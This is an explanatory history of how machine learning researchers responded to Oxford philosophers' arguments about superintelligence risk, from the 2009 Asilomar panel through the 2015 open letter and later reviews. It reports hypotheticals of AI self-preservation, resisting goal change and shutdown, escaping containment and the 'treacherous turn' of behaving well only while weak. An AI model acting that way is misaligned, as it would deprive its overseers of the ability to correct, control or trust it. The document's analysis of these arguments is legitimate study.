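# How machine learning researchers received philosophers' arguments about AI risk

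## What the Oxford philosophers argued and who was listening

Machine learning (ML) is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program gets better at a task by processing data, without a programmer writing out each rule. ML researchers study or build such programs. "AI researcher" is a broader term that also includes people who work on logic, planning and robotics.

From the early 2000s, a few philosophers at the University of Oxford argued that machines might one day become far more capable than people, and that people could then lose control of their future. They thought work on the problem should start long before such machines existed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known version of the argument, became a bestseller, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking helped to spread its warning. Many people who built AI systems were unimpressed. *The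 Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that those who saw no problem tended to work in the field themselves.

One possible explanation is a messenger effect, in which people respond differently to the same argument depending on who makes it. Researchers may have discounted the case because a philosopher made it, or taken it more seriously because the philosopher was at Oxford. They might also have responded the same way to anyone, given what machines could do in 2014. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing what the philosophers claimed and what their audience already thought.

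### The philosophers and their institute

Bostrom grew up in Sweden, studied analytic philosophy and theoretical physics as a graduate student, and wrote a doctoral thesis on using probability theory to infer how long humanity will last. In 1996 he joined an online group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Khatchadourian traces the book to ideas that Bostrom came across there. Bostrom told the magazine that the subject had traditionally "been occupied by cranks".

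In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, with money from James Martin, a futurist and technology millionaire. Bostrom wanted researchers who would work where there was "not yet a very clear methodology or a clear paradigm", as he put it in Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Anders Sandberg, an early recruit, writes in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the early FHI employed only three salaried researchers besides its director, and that its first major project concerned the ethics of human enhancement.

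AI began as one part of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and grew to dominate it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its staff reached about 40 shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

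Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who worked at FHI, published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers, in 2020. Sandberg credits Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, with bringing together the ideas behind effective altruism, a movement to find the ways of doing the most good. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, the first director of Oxford's separate Global Priorities Institute, has co-edited academic volumes on effective altruism and on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then.

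### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In an early paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as "any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". The definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect.

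Bostrom's book makes its case over many chapters and hedges nearly all of it. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, rebuilt the central argument as a set of linked premises. The argument follows, in a slightly different order.

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence, and there is a serious chance that they will do so this century.
2. The step from roughly human ability to something far beyond it may be quick.
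3. A very intelligent machine need not have goals that people would approve of.
4. Almost whatever its goals are, the machine would find power useful for reaching them.
5. People must therefore solve the problem of control beforehand, because a machine with the upper hand could stop them from correcting a mistake.

The conclusion, which many summaries overstate, is that catastrophe is a plausible outcome if nobody takes special care to prevent it.

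Part of Bostrom's case that machines can surpass people is that there are several ways it could happen. Programmers might write an AI, engineers might copy a human brain in software, or people might enhance their own minds and then build something cleverer. If one route fails, others remain. Digital minds also have lasting advantages over brains, since their owners can duplicate them, edit them and give them more hardware.

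On speed, the book offers a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort and skill that go into improving it (*O*, for "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (*R*, for "recalcitrance"):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

At first human engineers supply nearly all of *O*. Past a certain point the system does most of the design work itself, so *O* rises as *I* rises. In the simplest case, *O* is proportional to *I*. Intelligence then grows exponentially if *R* stays constant and linearly if *R* rises in proportion to *I*. If *R* rises faster than that, growth slows down. An intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving their own design) therefore depends on how the difficulty changes along the way, which the formula does not specify. In a favourable review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage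 (2015) thought that Bostrom had shown an explosion to be worth studying but had hardly settled whether one would happen. Brundage pointed to the researcher Katja Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster.

The claim about goals is called the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and that skill does not determine which ends an agent has. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts,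 even if such facts exist and fully grasping them would move anyone to act.

The thesis concerns only what is logically possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to install. Someone can accept it and still expect that the machines people actually build and train will have tolerable goals. The philosophical argument doesn't settle which goals a given training method tends to produce, which is a question for experiments.

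The claim about power, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to stay switched on even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed, since a future self with another goal would stop working on the present one. Money, raw materials, better technology and greater intelligence help with nearly any goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might rewrite its own goals to win the trust of trading partners or because storing a complicated goal takes too many resources.

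The standard example comes from the 2003 paper, in which Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Nothing in the example requires malice, consciousness or a malfunction. The machine acquires metal because more metal means more paperclips, and it prevents people from turning it off because they might do so, which would mean fewer. It could also use the matter in human bodies and cities. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, explained that Bostrom designed the example to expose the habit of imagining such machines as especially clever human beings. Critics have often taken it as a forecast, which Bostrom did not intend.

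Some methods of control limit what a machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and others try to shape its goals. Bostrom distrusts the first kind because a machine much smarter than its keepers may see ways out that they do not. He also distrusts testing. In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which smarter cars crash less and smarter drones kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, a lesson "based on science, data, and statistics, not armchair philosophizing". Then a project tests a far more capable system in isolation. The system behaves well while it is weak, because doing so serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

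On timing, the five premises commit Bostrom only to a serious chance of superintelligence this century. He wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a breakthrough in AI was close, or that anyone could say precisely when one would come. He thought machines were somewhat likely to surpass people during the century. He also wrote that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but argued that the usual alternative, ignoring the subject, was worse.

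### How machine learning researchers judge a claim

Machine learning researchers have a fairly settled way of deciding who is right. A researcher proposes a method, trains a system with it and runs the system on a benchmark, a shared set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring them. Other researchers review the paper for a conference, and anyone who doubts the result can try to reproduce it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the common test for computer vision when *Superintelligence* appeared. Khatchadourian reported that people misidentified about 5 per cent of the pictures and that Google's network had reached an error rate of 4.8 per cent, a result anyone could understand without a theory of vision.

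The argument was about machines nobody had built, so these researchers had no system to test and no score to compare. The treacherous turn added to the difficulty, since it implied that good results from today's systems would offer little reassurance about tomorrow's. An experimentalist could fairly suspect a theory that explains away favourable evidence in advance. Still, parts of the argument could be tested in weaker machines, for example by checking whether trained systems acquire goals nobody intended or resist having their goals changed. But the systems of 2014 were mostly too limited to make such tests interesting, and could barely guide a robot through opening a door.

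It also did not help that the dispute played out on blogs and in the popular press rather than in peer-reviewed journals, and that each side mostly encountered caricatures of the other. Sandberg writes that AI practitioners doubted whether there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's members responded by taking part in AI conferences and publishing there. They evidently believed that the form of their work was keeping practitioners from listening.

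Still, the two groups had some contact. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011 where an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Jürgen Schmidhuber for discussions.

The main ideas had come from outside philosophy. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, with pioneering papers on instrumental convergence. This is some evidence against the view that researchers received the arguments coolly because they came from philosophers, since people with excellent technical credentials had made the central claims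 for decades and the field had mostly carried on as before.

### The Asilomar panel of 2009

The best record of what AI researchers thought before *Superintelligence* comes from a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz had known Good personally. He told Khatchadourian that even researchers who thought such scenarios crazy or improbable should ask whether they could do something in advance about a bad outcome.

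AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. The list includes Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich, but nobody from FHI. The participants talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes three teams: one on near-term opportunities and concerns, one on more speculative long-term outcomes, and one on law and ethics.

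*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report from the panel's chairs, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex computer systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely one was. There is some tension between reassuring the public that radical outcomes are unlikely and recommending research into how likely they are. The report gives no count of opinions, so "overall" could mean anything from a comfortable majority to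 near-unanimity.

Selman and David McAllester, who led the long-term group, later described the discussion differently. Selman recalled the prevailing mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, would not say that he was 99 per cent certain of fifty safe years. "That feels like hubris to me," he told Khatchadourian. The two remarks are compatible, because Selman was reporting what most of the room expected and McAllester was considering how sure one must be before dropping the subject. But McAllester's own expectations were also far from the panel's. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a survey of researchers' opinions on the blog Slate Star Codex, cites a newspaper report in which he said that machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves and called this "incredibly dangerous".

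So the scepticism came first. The chairs' report named the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil as the sources of alarm, and did not mention the Oxford philosophers. Selman's later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that being an outsider did matter. He wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He also wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

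That is one participant's recollection, but other evidence fits it. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that getting a computer to describe an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.

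### Four reactions

ML researchers who met the philosophers' argument tended to respond in one of four ways, and often in more than one.

Some researchers rejected a premise. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern ML, suggested in early 2015 that intelligence might run into "a kind of wall" as problems grow exponentially more complex, so that computers could become as smart as people and know much more without becoming superintelligent. In Bostrom's formula, this would mean that *R* rises steeply. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford objected that AI was "eons away". That conflicts with the first premise, that superintelligence has a serious chance of arriving this century, but not with the other four. It also bears on whether anyone should spend time on the problem now.

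Others rejected the method. Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, granted that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and would not rule out that he was wrong about the pace of progress. But his answer was "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." This reaction is the easiest to confuse with a messenger effect, because "He is only a philosopher" may express contempt for the profession or a complaint that he has run no experiment. A computer scientist who made the same case without data would attract only the complaint about experiments.

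A third group rejected the philosophers' values. A researcher can accept that the danger is possible and still deny that it should take precedence over harms to people alive now, especially where the case for precedence multiplies a small probability by an enormous number of future lives. Better machines and experiments do little to settle that disagreement. By 2015 more researchers had begun to take ethical questions seriously, but most of them were working on privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom was dismayed, and told Khatchadourian he feared this work "would swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

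The remaining reaction was to accept the problem and restate it in technical terms. The Asilomar panel had partly done this in 2009, when it dismissed the intelligence explosion but also called for ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems in the same report. Researchers who take this approach can work on specifying goals correctly or keeping systems correctable without using the word "superintelligence". They may also never cite a philosopher, so citations alone tend to understate whatever influence the philosophers had.

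## Musk, Gates and Hawking spread the warning, 2014 to 2015

Stephen Hawking warned about AI in print before Bostrom's book came out. On 1 May 2014, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) prompted by the new film *Transcendence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was potentially "our worst mistake in history". Stuart Russell is a leading AI researcher and co-author of the standard AI textbook, but the newspaper's headline mentioned only Hawking. The other two authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists. The article ended with a complaint that few people did serious research on the problem outside non-profit institutes, and it named four of these, including FHI.

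On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that the book was "worth reading" and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second message from that day, in which Musk hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk gave no reason in either message. The American edition was not due until 1 September, according to *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (East Idaho News, 2014), so most Americans who saw the tweets could not yet check them against the book.

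By October Musk was calling for governments to regulate AI. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he had also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a journalistic book by James Barrat on the same danger. Musk's link with the field was as an investor in Vicarious, an AI start-up. He told CNBC that he had put money into it to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a return.

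Hawking returned to the subject in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014, saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He had been asked about the system he used to speak, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) quotes his reasoning, which was that AI would redesign itself ever faster, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He did not discuss what goals such a machine would have, which is central to Bostrom's case, so a listener could reasonably have wondered why a faster thinker would be dangerous.

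Bill Gates added his own warning on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected machines to take over many jobs first and to become intelligent enough "to be a concern" a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. The Week's *Bill Gates* noted that Eric Horvitz, the senior Microsoft researcher who had convened the Asilomar panel, had said nearly the opposite a few days before.

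On 29 March, at the Boao Forum for Asia, a business and political conference in China, Gates said he would "highly recommend" the book, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a note by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He was talking to Musk and Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, whose chief scientist had just become the best-known sceptic. The World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates* (2016) reports that Gates recommended the book again in 2016, along with *The Master Algorithm*, an introduction to machine learning by the researcher Pedro Domingos.

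Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote the longest defence of the idea, a two-part essay on his blog. He called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic and superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to come but unlikely to kill everyone. The machine would not need to be evil, he argued, since people kill bacteria when they wash their hands without wishing them ill. Soon afterwards he posted *Technology predictions*, a list of confident forecasts that had failed. He ended it with "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he credited to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

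Altman also argued from his experience as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways". A fitness function is the score that a program is designed to raise. He thought the danger was probably decades off but wanted governments to start regulating. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point a person would have to approve every round of improvement in self-improving software. He especially thanked Dario Amodei, an ML researcher then at Baidu who later co-founded Anthropic, for comments on the drafts.

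None of the four had done research in ML, though Altman came closest, with a student's experience. In December 2015 he and Musk announced their own laboratory, OpenAI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprints an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. "I expect that it will, but it will just be open source," Altman replied. Openness helps with the risk that one company will own such a machine, but it does little about the danger described in the book Altman had praised, a machine with the wrong goals.

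### The researchers' replies

Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, had taught AI at Stanford and founded the Google Brain project. His reply to the warnings is the one people still repeat. It comes from an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which the site Fusion first published in February 2015. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people might be dying of pollution there and the problem would be pressing, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

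Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far away. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method, which nobody had found. Ng said the loss of jobs was the bigger worry, and Higginbotham (2016) reported him making both points again a year later in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

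Ng's Mars comparison combines two claims, that the danger is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. The second doesn't follow from the first. Bostrom worried that solving the control problem would take longer than building the machine, and if he is right, there might not be enough time even if the danger is remote. But Ng had a fair point about how hard it was to do useful work. In early 2015 it was hard to name an experiment that an ML laboratory could run on controlling superintelligence, and a researcher who cannot think of one has a good reason to work on something else.

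In his other remarks, Ng doubted that software would "turn evil" or that the field was on a path to sentience, but Bostrom's argument in the book requires neither. In a LessWrong thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one commenter thought Ng had rejected the Hollywood picture of such machines and the idea that the danger was close, but that his view of the orthogonality thesis was unclear. The published interview mentions Musk and Hawking but not Bostrom, so it is poor evidence of what Ng thought of Bostrom's argument, or of whether he knew it.

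Oren Etzioni, who later polled AI researchers about Bostrom's claims, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", Khatchadourian reports. Etzioni's fuller objection appears in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), for which the technologist Ramez Naam collected replies. Etzioni wrote that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", because it assumes that a smart computer will create its own goals. Bostrom's argument doesn't assume this, since his paperclip machine pursues exactly the goal that someone gave it.

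A better objection is that people could perhaps build a very capable system that has no lasting goals and only answers questions, so that it has no use for power. Bostrom had considered this and told Khatchadourian that it was "not so clear" such a system would be safer, because "there might be agent-like processes within it". This was a guess about how future systems would work internally, and nobody in 2015 could check it.

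Etzioni also thought much of the disagreement was about time. He said nobody responsible expected anything "remotely like A.I." within five to ten years, while most computer scientists would accept that it could happen in a million years. Like Feigenbaum's "eons away", his objection was about the date and did not address how hard AI would be to control.

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and technology writer, refused to treat the matter as a debate. "People think it is about technology, but it is really about religion," he told Khatchadourian, and he described the believers as turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition. Of all the replies, his has the least to do with the argument, because he offers a motive for believing in the danger, and people can have that motive whether or not the danger is real.

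Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, is harder to classify. In February 2014, before the book and the tweets, he said that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time" (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). A year later he complained about people who asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from removing its own safeguards. "Most of these people are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists," he said, in a passage that Marginal Revolution reprints. This remark about credentials looks like a messenger effect, but his own position was fairly mild. He thought human-level AI was not near, agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues once it arrived, and wanted people to talk about them without acting yet. Asked to clarify, he said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising was something "we still need to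 think about".

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University thought the metaphor of an intelligence explosion misdescribed the risks. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) wrote that it made it sound as if researchers were handling "a kind of Smartonium", which would set off a chain reaction if enough of it collected in one place.

In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz published "Rise of Concerns about AI" in Communications of the ACM, a magazine that most academic computer scientists receive. Their own list of risks included programming errors, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, the difficulty of passing control between person and machine, and the effects on jobs and society. As an example of following instructions too literally, they described a self-driving car that drives dangerously fast because its passenger asked to reach the airport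 as quickly as possible. They thought a runaway intelligence explosion would contradict what is known about the limits of computation, but they did not oppose research on long-term risks.

The speeding car and the paperclip machine both go wrong because the instruction omits something its author cares about. But the passenger can stop the car, and engineers can fix it the next day, whereas Bostrom's argument depends on a machine capable enough to prevent people from stopping or fixing it. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, now headed *(misleading title removed)*, complained that Horvitz and Dietterich did not engage with the idea that superintelligence makes control "qualitatively harder". The commenter suspected that they did not believe such a machine was possible. If that was their view, their list is consistent, and the disagreement is about the first two premises.

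### Complaints about the press

Researchers directed some of their comments that year at journalists. In February 2015 LeCun told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that he disliked hearing that deep learning "works just like the brain". He said such talk led to hype, and that the field had gone through several "AI winters", when interest and money dried up, "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". The exchange appears in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*. To someone who remembered those winters, even a carefully hedged article predicting superintelligence was a threat to funding.

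Bostrom was unhappy with the coverage too. In *A Difficult Topic* (2015), he complained of a tendency to "assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché", and found it bizarre that people kept bringing up science fiction films. Brundage criticized the many opinion pieces that claimed to refute Gates and Musk by listing what AI could not yet do. Bostrom's book had never claimed that machines with those abilities were close.

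The sceptical press also simplified. Popular Science interviewed several deep learning researchers for *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), and their answers were milder than the headline. LeCun called Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". The magazine did check Musk's claim that the leading AI companies "have taken great steps to ensure safety". Its reporter asked Vicarious, a company Musk had invested in, what it was doing about superintelligence, and learned that it was doing nothing.

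### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had founded with the ML researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and others, gathered about 70 researchers in Puerto Rico for three days from 2 January 2015 to discuss AI safety. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that the organisers invited no journalists and would not release a full list of attendees, because they wanted people to speak freely. They had been planning the meeting for at least six months, so they started before Musk's tweet.

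AI practitioners, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety attended. "These are not people who are usually in the same room," Tegmark told Khatchadourian. Someone had advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom led his session, people were ready to listen to each other.

The open letter from the meeting appeared about a week later under the title "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". It said that AI could bring great benefits and that researchers should learn how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it listed concrete research that people could begin at once. It left superintelligence to a section of a longer companion document.

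Bostrom, Hawking and Musk signed, as did many of the people who built modern ML. In the blog post *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the data scientist Korbonits (2015) singled out LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning. Horvitz, Ilya Sutskever, Peter Norvig of Google and Etzioni, the critic of the Frankenstein complex, also signed.

In the same week Musk pledged ten million dollars for the Future of Life Institute to give out as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. Popular Science had just reported that the letter had little to do with superintelligence, and it had to add an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in the subject. Khatchadourian writes that researchers applied for the grants instead of mocking Musk. That July the institute announced 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. FHI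 helped to evaluate the proposals and also received one and a half million dollars, an arrangement that a sceptic could fairly have questioned.

Grant applications are weak evidence that researchers had changed their minds, since academics routinely describe their existing work in whatever terms a funder likes. But the applications are relevant to Ng's objection that he did not know how to work productively on the problem, because within months several hundred people had proposed plans for working on parts of it.

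### What the letter left out

The letter kept the concern in *Superintelligence* that machines may not do what people intend, and its advice to start work early. It left out the book's claims that there is a serious chance of superintelligence this century, that machine ability could jump suddenly, that a machine might seek power and that humanity could end, so a researcher could sign it without believing any of them.

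Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel, contributed to both the letter and the companion document, and he told Popular Science that one purpose was to calm the public. Superintelligence was one possible concern, he said, but "not that big of a worry for us". He thought it suitable work for "a few people", much as a theoretical physicist might calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster. He also doubted that adding resources to a system would necessarily produce an explosive rise in ability, because making a problem slightly larger can multiply the computation it requires.

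Selman did worry that systems with high-level goals might reach them by doing "something dramatically different than you could anticipate". Altman had seen this happen as a student, and Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated it with their car example. So the letter kept the part of the philosophers' case that programmers already knew from their own work.

Selman, Etzioni and LeCun supported the letter, but they are unlikely to have supported one that predicted catastrophe. The lack of such a prediction probably explains why the list of supporters was so broad, but it doesn't explain as well why so many ML researchers were willing to discuss the subject at all. The Asilomar panel had also avoided the strong claims and asked for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and no comparable movement followed in 2009.

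Deep learning had succeeded in the meantime. "Pretty much everyone sees examples of progress they just didn't expect," Russell told Khatchadourian. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, who had taken part in the Asilomar panel, said that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what the field knew, but that he no longer did. Musk's money and the presence of respected colleagues must also have helped. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

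The names of Musk and Hawking influenced coverage of the letter in a way its writers had not wanted. The letter was mild, but CNET and the BBC covered it as a warning of doom. This alarmed Krakovna, who had hoped to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Reporters wrote almost entirely about the subject that the letter had avoided. Researchers' complaints about outsiders that year were mostly about these celebrities, and hardly anyone objected that Bostrom was a philosopher.

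Opinion in the field kept shifting, though no one publicly announced a change of mind. In January 2016 MIT Technology Review published *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview with Yoshua Bengio (Bengio, 2016). Above the interview, the editors wrote that people who worried about dangerously intelligent machines were "misunderstanding the state of computer science". A doctoral student from Bengio's laboratory commented on the interview in a LessWrong thread, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. The student had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and reported that "he has moved on this issue".

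## Machine learning researchers review Superintelligence

The researchers who spoke to reporters in 2014 and 2015 were mostly responding to Musk and Hawking. A few others read *Superintelligence* and responded to the book itself. The fullest reply by a professor of machine learning was a 2016 blog post by Neil Lawrence, then at the University of Sheffield. Lawrence builds models that estimate the uncertainty in their predictions, and he thought Bostrom had made hardly any use of uncertainty.

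Four other researchers discussed some of the same topics. Ernest Davis of New York University, who studies commonsense reasoning, wrote *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI and had organised a conference at Oxford with Bostrom in 2012, wrote a long review called *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). Yorick Wilks, a specialist in language processing, gave a public lecture at Gresham College in London, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). François Chollet, an ML researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

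### Defining intelligence

Lawrence complained that Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming people in every capability but never defines intelligence. Lawrence's own working definition of intelligence was the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He argued that the lack of a definition let Bostrom combine different abilities to suit each scenario, giving the machine a person's cunning in one place and a computer's connections in another.

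Lawrence supported this with rough figures. A human brain may carry out a million billion operations a second, but a person can communicate only about 100 bits a second, so people compute about ten trillion times more than they can communicate. For an ordinary computer with a fast connection, the ratio is about ten. He suspected that emotional and social intelligence grew out of this bottleneck, because people who can say so little must guess what others are thinking. A machine without the bottleneck might never match people in these kinds of intelligence. He also suggested that improving one ability might worsen another, in which case nothing could beat people at everything.

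As Wilks quotes it, Bostrom's definition requires only that an intellect do much better than the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", so a machine could be hopeless at sympathy and still qualify. Bostrom had already defined intelligence in his 2012 paper as skill at planning and prediction. A machine that is better than people at engineering, strategy and hacking is dangerous enough for his argument.

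Davis's more damaging objection was that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and that his expectation of a rapid rise depends on doing so. Bostrom had observed that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse, and inferred that a machine would cross the smaller gap quickly. Davis replied that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities all people share, because Einsteins are rare. The smaller gap might therefore take a long time to cross.

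Rob Bensinger replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He noted that Bostrom had offered the equations only as illustrations. He also followed the philosopher David Chalmers in restating the argument without the word "intelligence". In this version, systems that program better than people could write systems that program better still, and other reasoning abilities would probably improve along the way. This avoids Davis's complaint about a single quantity but leaves open how fast the improvement would be, which Bensinger listed among the questions to settle.

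### Limits to prediction and to self-improvement

Lawrence's most technical objection is that intelligence must level off because good decisions depend on predictions. Every model of the world leaves things out, so its predictions drift away from the truth. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. A machine that starts with a thousandth of the error gains only about ten more days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Lawrence compared intelligence with machine tools, which engineers used to make better tools until parts were far more precise than anyone could cut by hand, though never infinitely precise.

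In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used a formal model of a reasoner that updates its probabilities as evidence arrives. He argued that there are important limits on how far such a reasoner can improve its predictions by modifying itself. A program cannot work out facts about the world that its data have no bearing on, however well someone rewrites it.

But a limit on intelligence undermines Bostrom's argument only if the limit is low. Lawrence tended to agree with Bostrom that intelligence would level off far above the human level, and doubted only that the results would be unimaginable. In a contest, it also matters how much further one side can see than the other, so a trader who could see ten days further ahead than everyone else would soon dominate the market.

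Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would bring greater power. He pointed out that brains grew enormously before humans appeared without giving animals comparable control over the world, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Bensinger answered that a program thinking a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. He granted that speed would help less when progress depended on something slow, such as building a particle accelerator.

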